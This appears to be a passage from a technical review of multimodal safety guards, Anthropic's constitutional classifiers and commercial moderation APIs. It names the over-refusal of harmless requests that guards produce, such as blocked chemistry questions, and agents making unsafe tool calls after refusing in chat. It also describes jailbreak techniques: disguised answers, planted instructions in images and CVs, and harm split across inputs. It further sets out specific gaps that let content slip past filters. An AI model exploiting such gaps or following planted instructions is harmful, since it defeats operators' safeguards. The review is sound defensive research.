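Jiang and colleagues gave the same tasks to text-only guards, guards for text and images, and guards that also take audio and video, but each guard received only the inputs it supports. Their own benchmark, Multi2AV-Safety, contains 11,024 harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound. Each request combines at least two of text, image, audio and video.

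In the table, the first four rows give F1 and the last gives recall, since every request in Multi2AV-Safety is harmful.

| Task | Qwen3Guard (text) | YuFeng-XGuard (text) | Nemotron-Guard 3.5 (text, images) | SingGuard (text, images) | Shieldstral (text, images) | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed requests | 75.1% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| Text with a picture | 71.7% | 49.1% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 51.8% | 96.8% |
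| Text with a video | 55.2% | 39.5% | 52.1% | 48.5% | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Answers about pictures | 63.1% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 65.4% | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Multi2AV-Safety | 35.5% | 32.1% | 33.9% | 59.6% | 40.1% | 71.5% |

On average, the three guards that take in images beat the two text-only guards by about 4 points on text with a picture and 11 on Multi2AV-Safety. The two groups were level on text with a video, and the image guards were a point behind on answers about pictures. Qwen3Guard, which received only the text, beat two of the three image guards on requests that included a picture, so the text alone must often have been enough to reveal the harm.

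The text guards did badly on Multi2AV-Safety partly because 4,325 of its requests contain no text. A text filter could therefore catch at most 61% of the full set. Assuming Qwen3Guard flagged none of the requests without text, it caught about 58% of those with text.

Small gaps in the table mean little because scores also depend on how a guard's labels are counted. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an F1 on text of 84.3% or 76.4% for Qwen3Guard, depending on whether "controversial" counted as harmful. That 7.9-point difference is larger than most of the differences between text and image guards.

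Multi2AV-Safety contains requests for harmful scenes, whereas chatbot users more often want information or help, so recall on this benchmark may not apply to chat. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 90.1% of harmful requests on Omni-SafetyBench, which is designed for models that reply in words.

### Harm spread over several inputs

A guard that takes in every modality can in principle catch requests whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together, such as the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. Multi2AV-Safety has 1,450 such requests, and Jiang and colleagues report that existing guards often missed them.

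Harmless material also made obvious harm harder to detect. Among undisguised requests with four inputs, GuardReasoner-Omni caught 88% when all four were harmful and 56% when only one was. In a more controlled test that kept the harmful part the same and added harmless inputs, the guard's recall fell from 73% to 56%. It had caught many of these requests before the additions, so missing information can't explain the drop.

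The researchers' own guard, PerceptGuard, addresses this in training by comparing the risk score for the whole request with the scores for its parts. Suppose a sentence scores 0.1 and a picture scores 0.2. If the two are harmful together, training penalises any combined score below 0.4, the higher score plus a margin of 0.2. If they are harmless together, it penalises any combined score above 0.25. If only one part is harmful, the combined score should be no more than 0.05 below that part's score.

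PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of the requests in Multi2AV-Safety. Its advantage came from disguised requests. On undisguised ones it caught 85.4%, about the same as GuardReasoner-Omni's 85.9%. Its training included 836 examples made with five attack methods that the benchmark also uses. The training examples and the benchmark share no scenarios, but a guard that hadn't been trained on those methods might do worse.

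### New categories, languages and formats

Operators change their policies, and people find new ways to cause harm. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a guard for text and images can detect when its policy doesn't cover a harm. They removed half the harm categories from the guard's instructions, then gave it unsafe items. The guard had to determine whether each item fitted a remaining category and, if not, suggest a name for the missing one.

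The 7B version of ProGuard scored between 57% and 68% F1, depending on the test set, at recognising that an item's category had been removed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15% and 43% because it tended to put such items in one of the remaining categories. But if half the items belonged to removed categories, a guard that always answered "none of these" would score 67%, so ProGuard's result isn't clearly good enough to use. The names ProGuard suggested for the removed categories scored between 6 and 33 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones.

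The test is also easier than handling a new kind of harm. Yu and colleagues removed the categories only from the instructions, so the guard had already trained on examples of each one. Since every item was unsafe, the test also doesn't show whether the guard would flag a new kind of harm as unsafe.

ProGuard often chose the wrong category when it used another organisation's list. With its own list, it chose the correct category for 70% to 77% of items. With four other lists, accuracy ranged from 77% for OpenAI's text categories to 30% for LlavaGuard's image categories. An operator that writes its own policy should therefore test the guard with that policy before relying on the guard's category labels.

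Safety training seems to carry over between modalities. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard with one modality left out, then tested each one on the modality it had missed. F1 fell by only 1.5 points for images and 2.3 for video, and it didn't fall for audio. The underlying model could already process images and sound, so this shows that a guard's safety training can carry over to another type of input it can already process.

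OmniGuard's audio result can be explained more specifically by the similarity between its speech training and one of its two audio tests. Both used typed prompts from the same collection, read aloud by a speech generator, and the training included 10,000 such prompts. The 7B guard scored 87.8% on that test, about twice its score on MuTox. When Zhu and colleagues left text out of the training, the guard did worse on the spoken prompts, so part of its skill with them had come from typed examples. The score on prompts read aloud therefore has the same limits as OpenAI's spoken tests of GPT-4o. Neither guard has a separate score for typographic inputs, so the tests also don't show how well either would handle the photographed note.

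Neither team breaks its results down by language, and OmniGuard's developers kept only the English part of MuTox. Both guards could be as weak outside English as AudioGuard's text classifier was.

The published tests don't cover long conversations or requests with several images either. GuardReasoner-Omni's instructions have space for one request and one answer. An operator could put a whole conversation in the request space, but the guard hasn't been trained on that format. Checking each turn separately would leave the same gap as in Model Armor. Recall dropped when Jiang and colleagues added harmless inputs, which is a reason to test the guard on long conversations and sets of images before assuming it can handle them.

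### Is the written reasoning worth the delay?

A guard that writes its reasoning before its verdict makes the user wait. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, GuardReasoner-Omni's 177 tokens would take 1.8 seconds. Its developers didn't test a version without reasoning, so their results don't measure how much the reasoning improves the verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues compared two versions of the 7B OmniGuard, one trained only on labels and the other on labels and explanations. Adding explanations raised F1 by 1.5 points for text, 1.2 for images, 1.6 for video and 2.1 for audio. On three tests that combined text with another modality, the version trained only on labels was less accurate than the original model on two, while the version trained with explanations was more accurate on all three. However, these three tests appear to contain only harmful items, so a guard that flagged more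 inputs of any kind would also have scored higher.

Even these gains may not depend on OmniGuard writing explanations at run time. The output format that Zhu and colleagues publish puts the verdict first and the explanation last. A language model produces its text in order, so if OmniGuard uses that format in operation, the explanation can't affect the verdict, and an operator could stop the output after the verdict without losing accuracy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations add delay but don't measure it.

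Jiang and colleagues trained PerceptGuard on explanations, but it returns a risk score in one step, without writing anything first. It can write an explanation afterwards if asked. The researchers built four versions, adding one kind of training at a time.

| Guard, all 3B | Reasoning before the verdict | F1, requests | F1, answers | Recall, Multi2AV-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni | Yes | 86.2% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
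| PerceptGuard, labels only | No | 87.4% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
| With risk comparisons between parts | No | 88.6% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
| With explanations in training | No | 89.0% | 72.6% | 82.2% |
| With labels for the type of attack | No | 89.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% |

Adding explanations to the training raised recall on Multi2AV-Safety by 6 points, but on the wider tests it barely changed the score for requests and slightly lowered the score for answers. The result in the second row counts most against written reasoning. A guard built from the same model, with about half of GuardReasoner-Omni's training data and no explanations, did at least as well on the wider tests and equally well on Multi2AV-Safety. That guard had a few advantages, including separate labels for the parts of some 9,300 examples, and its developers had a rival guard to promote. Still, the evidence so far doesn't justify making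 every user wait while the guard writes out its reasoning.

If an operator wants the reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning can be shorter. Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate, and it produced 52 tokens on average. A version that first learned from written examples produced 114, and neither was clearly more accurate overall. Getting the verdict immediately and generating an explanation only for flagged requests that a person will review would use less compute.

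### Harmless requests that the guard blocks

A guard's F1 score may not show how many harmless requests it blocks. Jiang and colleagues tested three guards on 550 harmless multimodal inputs. GuardReasoner-Omni 3B wrongly flagged 24.0% of them and PerceptGuard 8.5%. Qwen3-Omni, a general model they used as a guard, flagged 10.2%.

If one request in 100 is harmful and these rates apply, GuardReasoner-Omni would flag about 33 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches, and PerceptGuard would flag about ten. Everyday requests may be easier to judge than the 550 test inputs, but an operator would need a model that flags far fewer harmless requests to block automatically.

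The training data may be partly responsible. In the half that Jiang and colleagues reused, 5,115 of the 5,118 examples that combined text with a picture were harmful. A guard could reduce its training errors by treating any such combination as a warning sign, which would also raise its score on tests such as SPA-VL. This can't be the whole explanation, since PerceptGuard was trained on the same examples and flagged far fewer harmless inputs. But its training also penalised unjustified rises in risk when harmless parts were combined, which may have helped counter the imbalance. Developers could also add ordinary questions about ordinary photographs to the training data.

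OmniGuard has a similar problem with pictures alone, with a false positive rate of about 9% on UnsafeBench and 15% on VLGuard. Zhu and colleagues don't report these rates, but they can be calculated from OmniGuard's F1 and accuracy and the share of harmless pictures in each test. That share equals the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which called every picture safe. OmniGuard also missed about 35% of the harmful images in UnsafeBench, and raising its threshold to reduce false positives would likely make it miss more.

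Research from August 2026 found that guards can also be made to flag safe images. To the person who uploads such an image, the flag looks like an ordinary mistake. They may have received the image from someone else and be unable to tell why the service rejects it, and rewording the message may not help if the cause is in the image. A written explanation might make things worse by convincingly describing harm that isn't there. Users therefore need a way to appeal to a person who looks at the original image, especially if repeated flags can lead to a suspended account.

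## Text output screening as a backstop: Anthropic's classifiers

A written answer is text even when the request came as a photograph, a recording or a hidden line in a PDF. A text filter on the answer could therefore catch harm that the screens on requests miss.

In the example of the photographed note, where answers must be in English, a text filter on the chat box can't distinguish a note that says "answer in French" from one that says "keep it short". A filter on the answer can, because it receives a French sentence in the first case and a short English one in the second. It needs no OCR, and it would work just as well if the instruction were spoken.

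Screening a model's text output works only if the words of the answer reveal the harm and the filter receives them in time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed tests of a system that relies partly on output screening. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor. Both teams tested their own employer's product, although they paid outsiders, known as red teamers, to attack it.

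### Training from a written list

The "constitution" in the name is a list, in plain language, of content to block and content to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes buying or purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted side includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into training data in several steps:

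1. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering the items on both sides of the list.
2. The same model answered them, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Software produced variants of these examples, such as translations, paraphrases and versions that used known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers added harmless requests and answers collected from contractors.
5. They trained one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers.

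The permitted side of the list protects students from refusals and also helps the classifiers catch attacks. When the researchers left out the examples generated from it, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. A classifier that gives all chemistry a slightly raised harm score needs a high threshold to let homework through, which also lets through more harmful content.

An operator can address a new concern by editing the list and generating new data, without waiting for people to collect and label examples. But the variants Sharma and colleagues describe are all text.

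### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model produces it. To preserve this, the output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Here is how that might go for the French answer, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.8:

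| Answer so far | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Of course. | 0.03 | Continue |
| Of course. La | 0.35 | Continue |
| Of course. La bibliothèque | 0.94 | Stop and withhold the last word |

The system can't take back a stop, so the highest score so far decides the outcome, even if later words would have lowered the score. To match this, training gradually shifts from correcting the score at each position separately to correcting the running maximum. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive any correction.

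Sharma and colleagues got more accurate results from a classifier that reads a whole text and writes a verdict, but they chose a token-by-token design for answers because it was simpler to use with streaming.

A further difficulty is that the training labels describe whole answers. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this in a newer classifier by weighting the positions in each answer unequally. The weight at position t is

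w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_i/τ),

where z_t is the raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens (positive means harmful), τ is a constant, set to 1, and the sum runs over all scored positions.

If the scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. The classifier can therefore rate the opening of a harmful answer as harmless with almost no penalty, then raise its score when the harm appears. In an answer that is harmless throughout, a single confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

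### Why the later version also reads the conversation

The original output classifier received only the answer. Attackers exploited this by getting the model to disguise its answers so that they looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Anthropic gives the example of a model that referred to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Other attacks scattered a harmful request among harmless material, so the input classifier missed it.

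Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen the problem and trained the input classifier to block requests for coded answers. The output classifier was therefore never a fully independent backstop, because it relied on the input classifier to keep answers readable. The input classifier can do that only for requests it can read.

Disguise also makes a model less useful to the attacker. In tests of two attacks of this type, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

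Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the request first and then checks the answer in batches alongside the whole conversation. A term like "food flavorings" looks much more suspicious when the classifier can also see the message that introduced it.

Reading the context is expensive, however. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found an average of 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so a filter that reads only the output reads about 3% of the text. By their costing method, the two original classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the output classifier accounted for less than one percentage point of that.

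Cunningham and colleagues brought the cost back down by checking most exchanges cheaply. In their final design, a linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's internal vectors, scores every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

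With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3, the result is −0.25, so a low score from the larger classifier can cancel out a mild alarm from the probe. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the vectors. Its results also matched the larger classifier's less closely than a second, separate classifier's did, which helps explain why the combination caught more attacks.

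### Catch rates, refusals and cost

Anthropic reports that its 2025 classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers raised refusals on the company's chat service by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled.

An earlier prototype had faced a much tougher test, in which about 183 active red teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

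The best evidence for the backstop is a smaller comparison on a sample of the red teamers' requests. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

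For the newer systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk attacks, meaning those that got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found per million queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
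| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This is a large improvement, and it removes the usual excuse for not screening every exchange.

The fall in successful attacks is less certain. Red teamers found one high-risk attack on the last system in about 198,000 queries. At the rate in the first row, they would have been expected to find only 3.7, so luck could explain part of the difference. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between campaigns. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly every question in a field) for the two-classifier sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated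 tools.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which came from a different set of classifiers and a small sample. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for their own version of the older design. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

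Averages over all traffic also don't show which users are most affected by false flags. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA. They also blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions from real chatbot users even though the model would have answered them. A chemist would notice these errors far more than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

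### Which harms and which inputs

All these figures cover a narrow set of harms. The 2025 automated test covered only chemical weapons, and the red-teaming in both papers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues note that their chemical weapons classifiers weren't trained to detect plans for a bank robbery. In its products, Anthropic uses classifiers to block a similarly narrow range of weapons content, and it exempts some users from the classifiers.

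By 2026 the company had extended the approach to hacking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes cybersecurity classifiers that hand the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8, when they detect hacking. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Claude Opus 5 uses a probe and a classifier in sequence for this purpose, and that they allow users to search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that safety classifiers triggered less often with Opus 5 on a test called FrontierBench, with the rate falling from 42% to 5%. Evidently, what an operator chooses to block can affect false positives more than the classifier's design does.

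Cunningham and colleagues don't disclose whether their classifiers receive images. Sharma and colleagues describe theirs as language models trained on generated text. Their red teamers tried pictures of text, among other techniques, so the guarded model presumably accepted pictures, but the description of the classifiers doesn't mention pictures. The published success rates combine all the techniques.

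The central claim, that screening answers works regardless of the form of the request, therefore has no separate figure to support it. It remains plausible because an answer about a restricted chemical reads much the same whether the question was typed or sent as a photograph. The probe may have an extra advantage because an image affects the internal vectors it uses. However, Anthropic has not reported testing whether a probe trained on written exchanges would recognise harm in those vectors.

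### Answers that make sense only with the picture

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a street and a portrait of a neighbour, and the model replies "the third house on the left". The reply may reveal where the neighbour lives, which would be a serious breach of privacy, but its words are harmless on their own. A filter that checks only the answer would have to let it through or block every mention of a house.

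A text-only exchange classifier helps more when the user types "Where does she live?" than when the user types only "Which one?" and the rest of the meaning is in the pictures. It can't process the pictures, so it misses the same information as a text filter on requests.

The remedy is to give the output classifier the image too, as Meta did with Llama Guard 3 Vision, or to use the model's internal vectors. Either way, the operator is again screening images, but with the model's answer as extra evidence. This is rarely necessary for weapons instructions, which have to name their ingredients and steps to be useful, but it is necessary more often for privacy and harassment.

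### Spoken answers and generated images

A text filter cannot directly screen a model's speech or picture outputs. The operator can transcribe speech first, but this loses information and adds delay, as OpenAI's voice mode showed. Pictures have no equivalent of a transcript unless the harm is in written words, which OCR could extract.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how often models that produce both text and pictures give harmful results. Their benchmark has 6,802 cases across seven combinations of input and output. They wrote descriptions of forbidden results, then built a request for each combination, often from parts that looked harmless on their own. Three AI models rated the results, and their average ratings closely matched those of human annotators. The table gives the share of cases with a harmful result for the two commercial models.

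| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combining pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |
| Text from text | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text from a picture | 5.5% | 26.5% |
| Text from a picture and text | 12.7% | 36.0% |

GPT-5 produced harmful pictures several times as often as harmful text, so a text filter on its output would check the safer part. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the picture tasks used 781 forbidden results in seven categories of harm, while the text tasks used a different set of 1,226 in nine categories. Comparisons among the picture tasks are fairer because they share the same forbidden results. In those tasks, GPT-5 produced harmful pictures 26.4% of the time when the request was only text and 34.8% of the time when it had to combine pictures.

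Some of the open models reversed the pattern. OmniGen2 gave harmful text in 44.3% of the text-only cases but harmful pictures in 17.4% of the multi-turn edits. It may simply have failed to carry out the edits. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can score low on risk because it doesn't follow instructions, in which case the risk would rise as its abilities improve.

These results cover the models and any blocking their providers had built in. The benchmark didn't test a separate output filter, but the results show how much one would have to catch. For instance, the last row suggests that GPT-5 is about twice as likely to write something harmful when the request includes a picture. Because the output is still text, a text backstop would be especially useful here.

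For generated pictures, the equivalent backstop is a check on the finished image. OpenAI's image generator has one, and its benefit is clearest when the prompt check performs poorly. In the generator's thinking mode, which reasons and searches the web before drawing, OpenAI found that the prompt check caught only 47.8% of the requests that led to forbidden images, while the image check caught 76.9% of the images. Together they caught 87.5%, compared with 96.1% in the ordinary mode. The share of all test images that were harmful and undetected was still similar in the two modes, at about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in the ordinary one, because thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images.

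The weapons content that Anthropic's classifiers screen for can also appear in images. OpenAI asked its image generator for images such as infographics on making biological toxins, and an expert judged a few accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI now applies a version of its biological policy to every input and output image. It reports recall and precision on 772 test images comparable to those of its text screen, but doesn't give the figures.

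### Harm done through a tool

An agent can do damage without writing any harmful text. It can transfer money, change a school grade or open a patient's record, and then report to the user that the task is complete.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether models that refuse a request in conversation also refuse it when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how many led to an unsafe tool call in the other versions.

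| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Under pressure, Qwen acted on about 190 of the about 289 harmful requests it had turned down in chat. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. Without added pressure, the model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

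The tool versions named specific tools, unlike the chat version, so some of the gap may come from the wording. All five models are open and most are small, and Gupta and colleagues gave them only a set of tools. A commercial agent with newer training may behave better. Still, a good refusal rate in chat is poor evidence of how an agent will act.

The study didn't include an output filter, but the operator could send tool calls to one, since they are text. However, an instruction to change a student's grade from C to B looks the same whether it comes from a teacher or an intruder. The change is harmful if the sender lacks permission, and the text doesn't show whether they have it.

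Checks on actions can use that information. The researchers scored the calls with 20 fixed rules based on the tool's name and the values it receives. One kind of rule flags a call if an approval number is missing, and another if private data is going to an unapproved address. An operator could run similar rules before each call and hold suspicious ones for a person to confirm.

Such rules are fast and easy to audit. In the study, they flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. If one run in 100 were harmful and the rules caught every one, about a quarter to two-fifths of the flagged runs would be real problems. Their recall is unknown, because the same rules decided which calls counted as unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the agent's standing instructions also helped. It cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from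 63% to 39% for Qwen.

### Planted instructions with ordinary results

A planted instruction can also lead to an answer that looks normal. In the earlier example of the recruiter and the CV with a hidden line, the answer is "recommended for interview", which the system also writes about good candidates.

Screening the conversation along with the answer could in principle help catch answers that follow the candidate's instructions instead of the recruiter's, if the screen could also distinguish the recruiter's words from the CV's. Anthropic's classifiers don't do this, and training one that does would require different examples from those based on a list of forbidden topics.

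If a planted instruction leads to an action, such as an email to an outside address, a rule on actions may stop it. Such a rule can't catch a slanted summary or recommendation, because there is no action to block. The operator therefore still has to screen incoming documents, and a person should make any important decision without relying on the model's summary alone.

### Text that the user has already seen

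When an output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user has already seen the first part. To measure how often that part is harmful, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their classifiers blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output classifier blocked, they kept the text up to the point where the score passed the threshold and had a model judge it. In 117 cases (1.17%), that text was already harmful. If the 330 attempts that the classifiers didn't block are included, up to 4.5% of attempts could have given the attacker something useful.

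Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar figure for the newer system. In their tests on stored attacks, they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how many succeeded.

An operator can reduce the problem by delaying the display of the answer. If the app always holds back the latest 128 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second, the user waits an extra 2.6 seconds at the start and then reads at the normal speed. Holding back an entire answer of average length (607 tokens) would take about 12 seconds, which would be irritating in a chat but hardly matters for a report or an email that the user reads later.

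The delay works only if it is implemented correctly. During the 2025 red-teaming, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

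## What screening non-text inputs costs and covers: commercial moderation services

Anthropic trained its own classifiers, but an operator that doesn't want to do that can send each request or answer to a moderation service, which returns scores or a verdict. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer services that now accept images in some form, but these services check for different harms and sometimes check only part of an image.

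### OpenAI's six image categories

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a free model, based on GPT-4o, that scores both text and images. The model covered images in six of its 13 categories: two for violence, three for self-harm, and one for sexual content that doesn't involve minors. The other seven, which covered harassment, hate, advice on illicit acts, and sexual content involving minors, worked only on text. OpenAI said it was working to extend image support to more categories.

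OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, still listed the same six categories for images in August 2026, nearly two years later. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, from June 2026, still describes the model released in September 2024. OpenAI has added a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse but offers it only to approved organisations, and it doesn't work with the option that returns moderation scores alongside a model's answer.

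OpenAI's moderation guide gives "how to shoplift" as an example of text in the illicit category. If an application sends only a photograph of those words, the service doesn't check it for illicit advice. The guide says the service returns a score of 0 for text-only categories when it receives only an image, although the sample output shows small positive scores, such as 0.0012 for harassment. A score near zero normally means the classifier found nothing, so a developer could easily mistake an unchecked category for a safe one. Another field lists which types of input each score applies to, and it is empty for unchecked categories.

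An operator can close much of this gap by running OCR on the picture and sending the extracted words as text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V in 2023.

### What the four services accept

Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a Guardrails feature that checks pictures for the widest range of harms, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. The limits for Azure come from Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* and a newer training exercise, *Exercise*. The source for the picture formats for Google's Model Armor is Bifrost, a third-party gateway that passes requests to Model Armor.

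| | OpenAI moderation API | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Azure AI Content Safety | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | June–August 2026 | July 2026 | December 2025 and May 2026 | May–September 2026 |
| Harms checked in pictures | Violence, self-harm, sexual content without minors | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence | Threats, sensitive information, breaches of policy |
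| Picture formats | Not specified in the guide | PNG, JPEG | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WEBP | JPEG, PNG, BMP |
| Largest picture | 20 MB | 4 MB, 8,000 × 8,000 pixels | 4 MB, 7,200 × 7,200 pixels | 4 MB |
| Documents | None; text and images only | None; text and images only | Up to five, in the check for prompt attacks | PDF, Office and text files |

None of the four services lists a check for audio, so an operator with a voice product has to screen a transcript or run its own guard model.

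Limits also change. Microsoft listed a maximum image size of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels in December 2025 and 7,200 by 7,200 by May 2026. An application written for the old limit might still shrink photographs before screening them, which could make small text illegible to the filter.

The services also differ in whether they can check a picture and text together. OpenAI's model can, and self-harm is one of its image categories, so it could in principle flag the earlier example of "I want to fly" typed alongside a picture of a person on a rooftop. In June 2026, Microsoft had a combined check in preview, available only in certain regions. Model Armor has no combined check.

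Google Cloud lists text filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material, prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Vendors' claims about language coverage are hard to compare. In 2024, OpenAI tested its model in 40 languages and said it beat the previous model in 98% of them. AWS claimed support for up to 60 languages in its Standard tier (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). Microsoft said in 2024 that it had specifically trained and tested its models in eight languages, though they could work in others. These claims seem to be about typed text, so they don't show how well a service reads a handwritten note in Bengali.

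OpenAI's moderation API is free, with rate limits. As of August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* charges $0.00075 per image and $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each, so an image costs as much as five text units. Microsoft sells its service in two tiers, F0 and S0. An operator considering Microsoft or Google would need a current quote for its own region and volume.

### Gaps in the settings

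AWS's image filter evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in a picture. A photographed letter could contain 300 words, and a model that reads the whole letter would receive 200 that the filter hadn't checked. OCR can help here too, if the operator sends all the extracted text to the text filter. For a letter of 3,000 characters, this would add three text units, or $0.00045, plus the cost of the OCR.

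The filter is also off by default, and its coverage depends on the region. In July 2026 AWS offered all six image categories in four regions (Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo), but only four categories in eight other regions, where the feature was in preview. AWS's sample code turns on image checks for four categories and checks only text for misconduct and prompt attacks, so a developer who copied it in Virginia would miss two available image checks.

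According to AWS, a message to a model on Bedrock can include text, images, documents, video and audio. But when a developer marks part of a message for screening, AWS's *GuardrailConverseContentBlock* allows only text or an image, so an operator can't assume that Bedrock's filter covers every kind of file the model can open.

Model Armor's coverage depends on how the operator connects to it. Google Cloud states that Model Armor's direct interface scans text, documents and images. Among the built-in connections to other Google Cloud products, only the one for Gemini Enterprise supports documents, and the rest scan only text. Bifrost, a third-party gateway, can send images to Model Armor but not PDFs or other files. LiteLLM, another third-party gateway, sends PDFs and Office files but lets images through unscanned.

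Azure accepts animated GIFs but analyses only the first frame. An application that gives the model the whole animation should either split it into frames and screen each one, or send the same single frame to both Azure and the model instead.

### When a check fails

A service can also be down, slow or over its limit. The operator then has to decide whether to let unchecked requests through (failing open) or block them (failing closed).

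If a check can't finish, OpenAI's moderation option returns an error in place of the scores. The model still answers, so the application has to look for the error before it shows the answer. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway with separate settings for requests and answers. In its example, the gateway waits up to two seconds for the check and blocks either one if the check fails.

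Failing open is riskiest when traffic is heavy, since that is when checks are most likely to time out. AWS's default limit is 25 images per second, and customers can't change it. An operator handling a million images a day averages 11.6 per second, so it would exceed the limit whenever traffic rose to a little over twice the average. If it also failed open, some images would go through unscreened at the busiest time of day.

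### How long a check takes

Part of the delay comes from sending a large file to the service and waiting for a free machine, and the rest comes from encoding the input and writing the verdict. Avinash and colleagues measured the second part for Protect, their company's guard model, which takes text, images and audio directly and can write an explanation after its verdict.

| Input | Median time to verdict | Time within which 95% of verdicts arrived | Median time including explanation |
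|---|---|---|---|
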